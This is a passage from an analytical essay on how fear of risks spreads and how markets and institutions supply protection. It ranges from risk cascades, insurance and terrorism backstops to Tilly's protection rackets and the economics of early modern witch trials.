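The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000 and later at 1 in 250,000, about one-sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. Kuran and Sunstein also cite a United Nations panel which found that Alar was not dangerous to people. In a footnote, they mention a 1998 article in which David Rall and Philip Landrigan defended the warning as "based on solid science". If the EPA's later estimate was right, Alar would give cancer to about four in every million children exposed, a real risk that the NRDC greatly exaggerated.

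The third example is the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of a bomb or a missile spread immediately. Kuran and Sunstein believe that officials privately doubted the rumours but feared that a denial would seem callous. A White House commission proposed new measures against terrorism within 45 days, and President Clinton approved most of them within another month. The measures cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. By making flying slower and more expensive, they may also have led some travellers to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

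In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank of TWA Flight 800, probably after an electrical fault. This supports Kuran and Sunstein's view that the public feared the wrong cause, though the hijackings of September 2001 showed that terrorism against airliners was not a trivial danger. It is also unclear how much of the fear came from a cascade, which by Kuran and Sunstein's definition begins only when some people's alarm alarms others. Millions of people learned of the crash at the same time, and probability neglect could have frightened many of them even if nobody around them was alarmed.

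### Moral panics and threats to survival

Sociologists had studied exaggerated alarm for decades before 1999. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) examined the reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in English seaside towns in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the damage, and police and magistrates cracked down. Cohen argued that the coverage turned the young people into "folk devils" whom the public could blame for wider troubles. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), listed five marks of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards a group of supposed culprits, broad agreement, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and a sudden rise and fall.

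Their account predicts that a panic will have a villain, whereas a cascade could spread fear of an asteroid as easily as fear of a gang. Hooker filled that role at Love Canal. The experiments in which people felt more threatened by nuclear waste than by equally dangerous natural radon also fit their account, although they measured individual reactions and not a panic. Cohen's study also predicts, unlike the cascade model, that publicity and heavy policing can produce more of the behaviour people fear. He thought they had drawn more young people to the beaches.

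Securitization theory comes from a group of international relations scholars known as the Copenhagen School. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security* (1998). It describes how someone, usually a political leader, declares that a danger threatens the survival of a state, a people or something else of great value, and claims the right to break normal rules to stop it. The issue becomes a matter of security only once the relevant audience accepts the claim.

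In securitization theory, the speaker's position matters more than the number of people raising the alarm. A president may need to convince only a legislature or a few generals, so exceptional powers can grow without widespread public worry, which the cascade model would not predict. Securitization theory also predicts measures such as secrecy, emergency powers or suspended procedures, whereas a cascade might lead only to a stricter rule about pesticides. Love Canal had elements of both. Carter's emergency declaration released federal money at once, as securitization theory would suggest, while Superfund went through Congress as an ordinary bill.

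Scholars of securitization can study how a claim about a threat gains acceptance without deciding whether the threat is real. But to call a reaction disproportionate, as Goode and Ben-Yehuda do, researchers need some measure of the danger that does not come from the people who are alarmed.

### Telling a cascade from learning

The main objection to using any of these theories as a criticism is that true warnings spread in the same way. If the dump beside the ten families had been lethal, the families would have spoken in the same order. Kuran and Sunstein grant this, and write that campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. For instance, when people who complained about second-hand smoke seemed merely prissy, no individual could change that attitude, so it took campaigners to make objecting respectable. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their three cases because they illustrated the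 theory well, so the cases don't show how often cascades mislead.

Independent measurement is the best way to find out whether an alarm is justified. In the example of the dump, that means asking how many of the eleven speakers had looked in their basements, and then testing the air. An alarm based on many separate observations is more credible than an equally loud one based on a single report.

How people respond when the evidence changes also helps show whether they are learning from it or caught in a cascade. People who are learning should become less afraid when the news is good as well as more afraid when it is bad. When the estimated risk from Alar fell from 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 111,000, someone who accepted the new figure had reason to be about 26 times less worried. Fear at Love Canal kept growing in 1978 after scientists began to signal that others had overstated the dangers, which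 looks like a cascade. But early in 1979 Congress heard new studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage and disease, and the press treated them as sound. Other scientists did not discredit the studies until two years later, so a resident who became more frightened in 1979 may have been following the best evidence she had.

Anonymous surveys could show how much a cascade depends on people hiding their doubts. If people express much more alarm in public than in private, they are probably exaggerating it to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein recommend such surveys but cite none from Love Canal, so their claim that residents and officials there concealed their real views rests on their interpretation of the episode.

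### The proposed safeguards

Most of Kuran and Sunstein's remedies would slow governments down until somebody has measured the danger. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind new regulations, and agencies would compare costs with benefits. Cost-benefit analysis can also support regulation, and Kuran and Sunstein say it amply justified removing lead from petrol. Scientific review works less well when a story spreads quickly. The EPA had intended to have the Love Canal chromosome study reviewed, but a leak put it on the front page of the *New York Times* first.

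Kuran and Sunstein also propose a website where anyone could look up the best estimate of a risk, preferably run by a private organisation because people might distrust a government one. The site would have to explain its figures. At Love Canal, the local health department gave residents reassuring numbers without explaining them, and one mother took them as proof that her children were in danger. Even clear figures may not reassure people who suspect a cover-up, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that many people would never consult the site.

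Kuran and Sunstein are more hesitant about laws that let food producers sue people who spread false alarms, which twelve states had adopted by the time they wrote. These laws generally applied only to statements the speaker knew to be false, but Kuran and Sunstein concede that they could still frighten people into keeping quiet about real hazards. Such a law probably would not have helped the apple growers either, who sued the broadcaster for defamation under existing law and lost because they could not prove its statements false.

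The most ambitious proposals would give new powers to the people who judge risks. A congressional committee would rank dangers and have a say over legislation and budgets. The White House office that reviews regulations would gain authority to set priorities, and would be expected to draw attention to both neglected and exaggerated dangers. Officials with those powers could stop a costly mistake like the one Kuran and Sunstein see in Superfund, but they could also delay the response to a true warning while they waited for proof. Kuran and Sunstein were certain that lobbies would try to influence the committee for their own benefit, and hoped that publishing its rankings would make this harder.

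## Private markets for protection

People alarmed about a danger, with or without good reason, may look for protection to buy. They then have to judge the product as well as the danger, and the product can be harder to judge. Protection against rare dangers is often a *credence good*, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality, or whether they needed it, even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding it to an existing classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, illustrates the older categories with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it.

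A driver whose mechanic has replaced her brakes knows that the car stops, but not whether the old brakes would have lasted another year. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a customer still worries after paying the bill, because it may have included work nobody did or treatment she didn't need. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review research on such fraud, including overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging. A security firm could do all three by selling a warehouse too many cameras, fitting ones that don't work in the dark, or billing for patrols its guards never made.

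### What ten quiet years teach

The rarity of a danger makes the buyer's problem much worse. Take again the house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in any year, and suppose its owner buys a device that is supposed to prevent every fire. If the device is perfect, ten years without a fire are certain. If it is useless, their probability is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.990:

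1 / 0.990 ≈ 1.01

Ten years without an incident are only 1.01 times as likely with perfect protection as with none. An owner who began by thinking the device equally likely to be perfect or useless should therefore raise her confidence that it is perfect from 50 percent to 50.25 percent. She would need about 3,000 such years at her own house to get 20-to-1 evidence that it is perfect rather than useless.

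If a company claims that its device gives perfect protection against fire, a single fire refutes the claim. If it claims only that the device halves the risk, a fire is twice as likely with a useless device as with one that works. A buyer who was 50 percent confident that the device worked should therefore still be 33 percent confident after a fire.

Reputation does little to help buyers tell effective devices from useless ones. If a company sells a useless fire-prevention device to 1,000 households, about 990 of them will have no fire in ten years and can honestly tell their neighbours that it has never failed. A competitor whose device halves the risk will have about 995 such customers out of 1,000. Someone who asks a few dozen people for a recommendation has almost no chance of noticing the difference.

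This also affects which products survive. Suppose a perfect device costs $120 a year to supply and prevents $200 a year in expected losses, while an imitation costs $20 and prevents none. If buyers believe half the devices on sale are imitations and pay no more than the average benefit, they will offer up to $100. The honest company can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. George Akerlof described this process in 1970 with the example of used cars. But used-car buyers eventually find out they have bought a bad car and stop paying for cars like it. People with an imitation fire device may never find out, so the imitations can go on selling.

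Frightened people can overpay for protection without making its suppliers rich. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of an insect repellent too weak to bother insects. Its buyers waste their money, but competing producers cut the price until it only covers their costs. Suppliers make a lasting profit only if something keeps competitors out, such as a patent, a licence or a trusted name.

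Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested several remedies for credence-good fraud in an experiment with 936 participants, reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Making sellers liable, so that they had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem, made a large difference. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received or letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

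Liability is hard to enforce when most failures are never discovered. One solution is a guarantee. If one unprotected house in 1,000 burns down each year, a company that promised $200,000 for every protected house that burned down would expect to pay $200 a year per house with a useless device and nothing with a perfect one. This gives the company a reason to sell a good device, but only if it has the money to keep its promise. A company that makes such promises to thousands of households is in effect an insurer.

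### Catastrophe insurance after a shock

Insurance buyers can read what a policy covers, but they can't easily tell whether the company could pay all its customers at once. House fires mostly happen separately, but a hurricane can damage thousands of houses in a day. To survive such losses, insurers need plenty of their own money (capital) or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

*The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives an example in which a reinsurer agrees to pay 90 percent of an insurer's losses between $450 million and $600 million in a year. If a storm costs the insurer $650 million, the reinsurer pays 90 percent of $150 million, or $135 million. The insurer pays the other $515 million, including everything above $600 million.

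Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, found that most insurers had bought relatively little reinsurance against large events, and that premiums were high compared with expected losses, especially after a catastrophe. Standard theory implies that insurers should be keenest to cover their largest possible losses, and that cover should cost little more than the expected loss. The purchases Froot examined most closely, by USAA, one of the ten largest car and home insurers in the United States, included no cover for the most severe events. He considered eight explanations and found the most convincing to be a shortage of capital combined with the market power of established reinsurers.

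A disaster can cause a shortage of reinsurance. Suppose reinsurers have $10 billion in capital and sell cover up to that amount. If a hurricane costs them $4 billion, they can safely promise only $6 billion until they raise more money. Outside investors know less about hurricanes than reinsurers do and may take time to persuade. Meanwhile, insurers who have just seen the damage a hurricane can do may want more cover than before, and they have to compete for the reduced supply.

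Reinsurance prices can rise after a disaster because fearful insurers want more cover, or because reinsurers have lost capital and have less to sell. The amount sold distinguishes the two, since it would rise with the price in the first case and fall in the second. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, used 25 years of contracts to test which explanation fit. Catastrophe losses in 1992–94 came to $38.6 billion in 1994 dollars, more than the $34.6 billion total for the previous 43 years. The price of catastrophe reinsurance more than doubled over those three years and then began to fall. Froot and O'Connell concluded that reduced supply, more than increased demand, explained most of what happened in the market after a loss.

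This finding weakens the claim that suppliers of protection profit from fear. Reinsurance prices would have risen after 1992 even if nobody had become more afraid, and many reinsurers had just paid out large sums. But a reinsurer that still had plenty of capital could profit from its competitors' losses, and if it had market power, it could charge more than the shortage of capital alone justified.

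The market tightened again in the 2020s. Even before Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2022) reported that reinsurers were leaving catastrophe business because they thought prices were too low, and that other investors were retreating too. Webel (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that insurers in many areas had responded to Ian, the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires and smaller disasters by raising prices and cutting their exposure. He also mentioned inflation and higher interest rates, so disasters were not the only cause. American property and casualty insurers went from a $21.3 billion underwriting loss in 2023 to a $22.9 billion gain in 2024. Reinsurers' capital grew from $607 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2025, and prices began to soften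 in the same year as the Los Angeles fires, when a market driven mainly by fear should have become more expensive.

### Terrorism insurance and the government backstop

Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism like any other cause of damage, at no extra cost. The 11 September attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money. According to Webel, that was about four times the property insurance losses from the rest of the 20 largest terrorist attacks combined. Immediately afterwards, businesses could hardly find terrorism cover at any price. This also alarmed lenders and builders, because banks often won't lend for a building without insurance.

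Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). The law requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and promises that the government will pay part of the cost of a very large attack. It does not cover homeowners' policies. Before the government pays, the Treasury must certify the event as an act of terrorism. Under the 2025 terms, given in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers' losses for the year must also exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that, with a cap of $100 billion on total losses.

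Suppose an insurer with $5 billion in such premiums is the only one affected by an attack that costs it $3 billion:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurer's deductible (20% of $5 billion) | $1 billion |
| Remaining loss | $2 billion |
| Government's share (80%) | $1.6 billion |
| Insurer's total cost | $1.4 billion |
| Amount the Treasury must later recover (140% of its payment) | $2.24 billion |

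The Treasury would recover the $2.24 billion through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. For an attack of this size, the government mainly spreads the cost over time and across the industry. In a much larger attack, taxpayers might never get all their money back. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this support, unlike with ordinary reinsurance.

The government has never paid out anything, because the Treasury has never certified an attack. Between 2003 and 2023, insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums. The lack of a certified attack in those 21 years doesn't show that the danger barely existed, and it reveals little about whether the price was fair. The premiums averaged $3.25 billion a year, enough to pay for a $60 billion attack about once every 18 years. If attacks of that size happened that often on average, there would still be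 about a 31 percent chance of 21 years without one. This comparison is rough because it ignores inflation, insurers' expenses, smaller attacks and the government's share of losses.

The price of terrorism insurance fell as the attacks receded into the past. Webel cites survey data showing that the median charge fell from more than 7 percent of a business's property premium in 2003 to around 3 percent later. Insurers now include about a third of terrorism cover in broader policies without a separate charge, which suggests they think some customers face little risk.

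Congress created the TRIA programme as a temporary measure that would expire in 2005, but extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The government's share of the risk shrank over that time, as insurers' deductible rose from 7 to 20 percent of premiums and their share of losses above it rose from 10 to 20 percent. The only expansion came in 2007, when Congress added attacks by domestic terrorists. TRIA therefore supports the claim that institutions created in a crisis persist, but not that they keep growing.

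Whether private insurers still need the backstop is uncertain. The capital behind American property and casualty insurance roughly doubled after inflation, from $523 billion at the start of 2002 to $1.08 trillion at the end of 2024, but it also has to cover hurricanes, fires and all other insured losses. When Congress let the programme lapse for 12 days around New Year 2015, terrorism exclusions that insurers had written into some policies took effect. GAO, Congress's audit office, expects insurers to limit cover or leave some markets if the programme ends. Its analysis relied partly on information from the industry, which has an interest in keeping free government support, but the 2015 exclusions are consistent with that forecast.

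Buyers as well as sellers have campaigned to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism's *Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review* (2026) describes the coalition as a group of insurance customers, including property companies and banks, that formed immediately after the September 11 attacks. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners and managers of commercial buildings, supported its own appeal by listing three plots that the FBI said it had foiled in the previous 90 days. It also argued that owners need cover to satisfy their lenders. Some businesses may therefore buy terrorism insurance without being afraid of terrorism.

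In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend the programme through 2034, and on 28 September the Senate passed its own extension to 2034 without opposition (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Starting in 2029, the House bill would raise the minimum loss for certifying some attacks from $5 million to $10 million (Legal Newsline, 2026, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). Because the two bills differ, Congress must agree on one text before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 or start again with new bills. Either way, current law keeps the programme running until 31 December 2027.

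A terrorism policy can also exclude the attacks the policyholder fears most. Most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whatever the cause. As Webel notes, a business may therefore have terrorism insurance but no cover against poison gas or a radioactive "dirty" bomb. A careful buyer can find these exclusions in the policy, but other buyers will have no occasion to notice them in an ordinary year.

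### Gun sales after mass shootings

Many Americans buy guns for protection, and sales often jump after a mass shooting. Some buyers may want to defend themselves against a similar attack, while others may expect the shooting to lead to tighter gun laws and want to buy before those take effect. The United States has no national register of gun sales, so researchers usually estimate sales from the FBI's count of background checks.

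Comparing sales by location can help separate fear of attack from concern about a proposed federal law. The law would affect buyers everywhere, but people who live near the shooting have more reason to feel in danger. If sales rise most there, fear of attack is probably part of the explanation. A rise elsewhere is harder to interpret, since news coverage can frighten people hundreds of miles away.

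The timing of a rise in gun sales can also help identify its cause. If sales rose before an election that seemed likely to bring tighter gun laws, with no recent shooting in the news, fear of the laws would be the more likely cause. These buyers may only be buying guns earlier than they otherwise would have. If so, sales should later fall below their usual level, and gun sellers would gain less than the initial rise suggests.

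A gun bought for protection and kept at home can kill someone by accident. An owner is unlikely to experience either an attack or a fatal accident, so she can't judge from her own experience whether the gun has made her household safer.

### Competition, testing and precautions

Markets for protection tend to have few suppliers when a newcomer needs a lot of money or a long record before anyone will trust it. Reinsurance requires both. Buyers who can't judge quality also have a reason to choose a company they have heard of, which makes entry harder even for a better one. When new suppliers enter, they usually bring prices down, as investors did when they rebuilt reinsurers' capital. They may not improve quality, because a newcomer can compete just as easily by selling a cheaper imitation.

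Records pooled from many customers can show whether a protective device works, which no single customer can tell. Among 10,000 houses like the one above, there would be about ten fires a year if the device were useless and about five if it halved the risk. Five fires in the first year would be between four and five times as likely with the better device as with the useless one, and 25 fires over five years would be more than 2,000 times as likely. The customers being compared would have to be similar, since careful people may both buy more protection and have fewer fires. Insurers already hold records of this kind, and the American insurers' Highway Loss Data Institute publishes claims by make and model of car.

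Testing can show whether protection works before the danger occurs. A laboratory can expose a hundred fire doors to flames in a few weeks. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 with support from insurers, began by testing electrical products for fire risk. Tests are less informative when the danger can't be reproduced or adapts to the protection, as terrorists do. The tester's quality may also be hard to judge, a problem that arises with safety audits of AI systems too.

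Insurers pay for damage, so they have a direct reason to reduce danger by requiring precautions. In 1835 a Rhode Island mill owner, Zachariah Allen, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer against fire. The insurer refused, so he and other mill owners formed their own company, which inspected members' mills and insisted on fire protection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, also combined insurance with regular inspections to prevent explosions.

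An ordinary insurer's interest in safety has limits. If it charges $260 to insure a house with an expected loss of $200, it has $60 for expenses and profit. Halving the risk saves it an expected $100 until the policy comes up for renewal. But if competition then lowers the premium in proportion, to $130, only $30 is left for expenses and profit. The insurer benefits when there are fewer fires than it priced for, but not if fire is no longer worth insuring against. Allen's company belonged to the mill owners it insured, so they kept the savings when fires became less frequent.

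## Protectors who cause or advertise the danger

Some suppliers of protection create the danger they protect against, and others profit by publicising a danger that does not exist. Tilly, a sociologist who studied how European states formed, observed in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that "protection" can suggest either a sturdy roof or a local strongman who takes money from merchants for not damaging their property. He used "racketeer" for someone who produces both a danger and the shield against it. He considered a protector legitimate if he provides a shield that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears, especially if he charges no more than his competitors.

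To apply Tilly's test, we ask whether the danger is real and whether it arises outside the protector's control, which gives four possible cases.

| | The danger arises outside the protector's control | The protector produces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Legitimate protection: Dutch water authorities hold back the sea | Protection racket: a gangster charges shopkeepers for not smashing their windows |
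| **The danger is not real** | Needless protection: a court tries a woman whose neighbours already think she is a witch | Fabrication: in 1931 Japanese officers set off a bomb on a railway their army guarded, blamed Chinese troops and used the incident to justify seizing Manchuria |

Tilly also called it a racket when a government protects people from an imaginary threat. That definition groups judges who sincerely believed in witches with officers who planted a bomb. Sincerity matters because better evidence might change the judges' minds, but not those of officers who already knew the truth.

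Many protectors fall between these cases. Tilly's example is a mobster who may be a brothel's best guarantee against police interference. A protector can also produce only part of a danger. For example, a company might build AI that can break into computers and also sell defences against such attacks.

A protector's profit does not show whether he is a racketeer. Tilly explains this with a model by the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes to keep enemies out and his subjects in line, spends 50 million on doing so, and keeps the remaining 25 million, which Lane called tribute. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of this tax, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access to world markets. Because of this 5-pound advantage, the merchant may be glad to have the prince even though he is overcharged. Lane expected a government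 that its citizens truly owned to keep both costs and tribute low, much as Zachariah Allen's mill owners kept the savings from fire prevention. He expected a king to seek as much tribute as possible, and officials who owned the government to do the same while also raising their own wages.

### War, taxes and the growth of states

Tilly thought that the rulers who built Europe's states had much in common with racketeers. A lord who wanted to defeat his rivals had to extract soldiers, food and money from the people he controlled, and for that he needed tax collectors, courts and accountants. He also had to disarm local nobles who might resist. Louis XIII of France, for example, took Cardinal Richelieu's advice and destroyed the castles of rebel lords. Each war therefore tended to leave behind a larger administration, which could raise more money for the next one. In Tilly's view, these rulers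 were trying to win wars and did not set out to build states.

French public finances fit this sequence. In 1522 Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1715 war had driven the national debt to about 3 billion francs, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. Johnson and Koyama (2014) found in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* that revenue per person from the taille, the crown's main direct tax, quadrupled between 1635, when France entered the Thirty Years' War, and 1660.

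These kings are hard to place in the table. Each faced real enemies, but his own army endangered his neighbours, who raised armies and taxes in response. No single king controlled the danger of war, though together they produced most of it. Their subjects also had some bargaining power and could win terms that a gangster's victims seldom get. Where people resisted strongly, rulers conceded courts, representative assemblies and guarantees of rights, which limited what the rulers could demand later.

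Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". It also describes only one way for an authority to gain the power to tax. The Dutch water boards gained the power to charge levies because of floods, which would have threatened low-lying land under any ruler.

### The Sicilian Mafia

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta described the Mafia as an industry that sells private protection. He traced its growth to the nineteenth century, when the end of feudalism brought more land and goods onto the market but the state was too weak to enforce agreements. In one of his examples, a cattle breeder expected the butcher to cheat him and knew that the butcher expected the same of him. They both paid a mafioso a share of the price to guarantee the sale. Because they both feared the mafioso, they could trade without trusting each other.

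Gambetta argues that the Mafia's customers often receive a real service. The mafioso did not invent the danger of being cheated, but if the breeder and the butcher learned to trust each other, they would stop paying him. He therefore has a reason to maintain distrust, for example by letting people cheat those who have not bought his protection. Gambetta relied heavily on testimony from mafiosi who had turned state's witness, which can show how the business works but not how much Sicilians would have trusted one another without the Mafia.

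### Witch trials as advertising

Witches posed no danger, so protection against them was worthless. Belief in witches was already common in medieval Europe, so churches did not need to invent the fear, and for centuries church leaders resisted popular demands to act on it. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a canon to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft, but by 1550 Christian authorities had reversed their position. Between about 1520 and 1700, European courts tried at least 80,000 people as witches and executed about half of them.

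*Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) argues that competition between churches caused the change. Before the Reformation, the Catholic Church had few rivals in western Europe and suppressed those it had. Leeson (2017) wrote in *Fortune* that a church with a monopoly had no reason to respond to public calls for witch trials. After Martin Luther's protest of 1517, many German rulers became Protestants and would not prosecute fellow Protestants for their faith. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed each prince in the Holy Roman Empire to choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Where the churches could no longer destroy each other by force, they had to attract followers. Both opened schools, Protestants asked for lower tithes, and both put witches on trial to show that they could protect people from the Devil.

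Leeson and Russ see the trials as advertising. People believed that executing a witch made a village safer. That safety would have helped Catholics and Protestants alike, so the prosecuting church gained mainly in reputation. Executions drew hundreds or even thousands of spectators, and preachers gave sermons about witchcraft beforehand. Most of the accused belonged, at least formally, to the same church as their prosecutors, which suggests that the trials were not just a way to kill religious opponents. One church's trials could also put pressure on the other to hold more. In 1628 Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Bamberg and Würzburg, both under Catholic bishops, were doing so, and he listened.

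### The data and the results

Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 European countries between 1300 and 1850. To measure religious competition, they listed 424 battles from Europe's wars of religion, fought between 1522 and 1654. Germany had 38 percent of the people tried and about a quarter of the battles, more than any other country.

They then compared the number of battles in each country and decade from 1500 to 1699 with the number of people tried. Each additional battle was associated with about 8 percent more people tried. This figure hardly changed when they allowed for trends that affected all of Europe, but it fell to about 3 percent when they also allowed for lasting differences between countries. For a country that would have tried 100 people in a decade without battles, the higher estimate implies about 218 people tried in a decade with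 ten battles, and the lower one about 136.

Modern borders do not match those of early modern Europe well, so Leeson and Russ repeated the analysis with squares 250 kilometres wide instead of countries. Each battle was then associated with about 10 percent more people tried, or 6 percent after they allowed for lasting differences between squares. They found no clear sign that trials were more common in the decades before battles, which would have suggested that something other than the battles was responsible.

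Even so, battles alone accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in the number of people tried (measured on a logarithmic scale). The main analysis also left out decades for which a country had no trial records, so it covered 233 of 420 possible combinations of country and decade. When Leeson and Russ counted those decades as having no trials, the estimated effects were usually larger.

They also tested three other explanations. Bad weather or falling incomes might have led people to look for scapegoats, and weak governments might have failed to restrain local courts. The table shows how much the number of people tried rose when each factor changed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied.

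| Rival factor | Effect of more battles | Effect of the rival factor | Effect of the rival factor on people tried per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder weather | 27–46% | 8–16%, not statistically significant | 13%, not statistically significant |
| Less urbanisation, a sign of lower income | 49% | 23% | 60%, against 39% for battles |
| Lower real wages | 48% | 67% | None that was statistically significant |
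| Lower tax revenue per person, a sign of a weaker state | 50% | 47% | None that was statistically significant |

Leeson and Russ conclude that weather, income and state capacity were unimportant compared with religious competition. The table supports this conclusion for weather, though they concede that historical weather data are poor. The support is weaker for income and state capacity, whose effects were sometimes at least as large as those of battles. Battles had a more consistent effect, which was significant in every comparison. But the wage data cover only eight countries and the tax data only six, and only England and France have data on all the factors.

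### Battles and religious competition

Leeson and Russ would have preferred to use the number of Catholics and Protestants in each territory, but no systematic figures exist. Battles are an imperfect substitute, because churches can compete for followers without a war, and armies may meet in a place for reasons unrelated to its people's religion. Switzerland had only 4 of the battles but tried the most people relative to its population, nearly 9,800 per million. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried about 250 people per million. Finland does not appear in the list of battles, yet it tried about 3,550 people per million.

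The timing raises a similar problem, because trials peaked around 1590 and 1610, during a lull in the fighting from about 1585 to 1615. Leeson and Russ reply that this was a religious "cold war", in which Catholics and Protestants formed military alliances and prepared to fight. That may be true, but then competition could be fierce when battles were few. The cold war explanation also fits poorly with their own check on timing. If rivalry built up before the fighting and caused trials, battles in the following decades should have helped to predict those trials.

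The result still has some value despite these faults. If battles measure competition with random errors, the estimated effect will tend to be too small. The bigger problem is that war could have caused trials without any competition for followers. Armies brought hunger and disease, for which people might blame witches, and disrupted the courts that might have restrained a hunt. Johnson and Koyama mention the East Anglian hunt of the 1640s, when witch-hunters exploited the breakdown of central authority in England.

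The statistical adjustments would not remove such an effect, since hunger and disorder came in the same places and decades as the battles. The tax data are too coarse to help, because they include figures for only four decades, which Leeson and Russ carried forward to fill the gaps. Leeson and Russ also counted only battles from the wars of religion. Wars between armies of the same faith would provide a better test, because they brought hunger and disorder too. If those wars led to just as many trials, religious competition would be a less likely explanation.

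### France, Scotland and the printing press

Johnson and Koyama's study of witch trials in 21 French regions between 1550 and 1700 gives more support to the theory of weak government. A typical increase in a region's tax revenue per person was associated with roughly half as many trials. In their account, taxation reduced trials indirectly, because the crown needed consistent courts to collect taxes, and judges who followed the normal rules of evidence could seldom convict anyone of witchcraft. Five or six regions held most of the trials, so the result depends heavily on a few places.

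Local courts can also increase alarm without trying to. A trial in one region makes people in the next more afraid of witches and more likely to demand trials themselves. Suppose two neighbouring regions would each hold 10 trials a year in isolation, but every two trials in one region create demand for one more in the other. If both courts meet this demand, each will hold 20 trials a year, 10 of them prompted by trials in the other region. A local court has little reason to care about the fear it spreads across the border. A central court responsible for both regions has more reason to refuse trials because it has to deal with that fear too.

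Central control did not always keep witch trials rare. Local courts in Scotland needed permission from Edinburgh to try a witch, yet in Leeson and Russ's data Scotland tried more people per million than any other country except Switzerland. The central government could also share the fear. King James set off a national panic in 1590 when he accused witches of trying to sink his ship.

*Elites, Weather Shocks, and Witchcraft Trials in Scotland* (Christian, 2017) found that trials increased after warmer years, which were good for farming. They also increased when prices rose for wool and herring, exports that brought money to the local elite, but not when oats, the main food crop, became more expensive. The scapegoat theory predicts the opposite. Christian argues that local elites had to pay for the trials and could afford more of them in good years. In Aberdeen in 1596, imprisoning one suspect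 cost £20, or 120 days' wages for a labourer. The published version, *The Political and Economic Role of Elites in Persecution*, reaches the same conclusion. Christian does not think this conclusion contradicts Leeson and Russ, since both religious competition and money may have mattered.

Ideas about witch-hunting could also spread without competition between churches. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) tracks first witch trials in 553 cities from 1400 to 1679. Cities began to hold trials after printers published witch-hunting manuals, and a trial in one city made trials in nearby cities more likely. The most influential manual, *Malleus maleficarum*, gave judges instructions for finding, questioning and convicting witches. It appeared in 1487, thirty years before Luther's protest, so competition with Protestants cannot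 explain why its author wrote it. Many later editions came out between 1574 and 1620, when trials were already common, so printers may also have been responding to demand.

The people of Wertheim may have been competing with their Catholic neighbours or simply copying them. Comparing the effects of trials in nearby cities of the same faith and of the rival faith could distinguish the two, because competition should make the rival's trials more influential, while copying need not. Religious devotion may also matter. Khalil and Panza (2025), in *Religion and persecution*, found that European cities with an established saint's cult were 11 percentage points more likely to persecute Jews and try witches. Doten-Snitker and colleagues note that historians generally attribute the witch-hunts to several causes acting together, and the statistical studies give little reason to favour a single cause.

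### Competition and the supply of alarm

Leeson and Russ make a plausible case that competition caused some witch trials, though they do not prove that it caused most of them. Johnson and Koyama's work suggests that many independent courts can also produce more alarm than one central court, even if the courts are not competing for followers. Both findings count against the assumption that people are safe from exaggerated fears as long as no protector has a monopoly.

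Protection against witches was an extreme credence good, because nobody could check whether an execution had prevented a hailstorm or saved a child. A church could try to win followers by holding more trials and making them more public, but it could not show that its trials worked better. A sceptical church that refused to hold trials might seem unable or unwilling to protect people.

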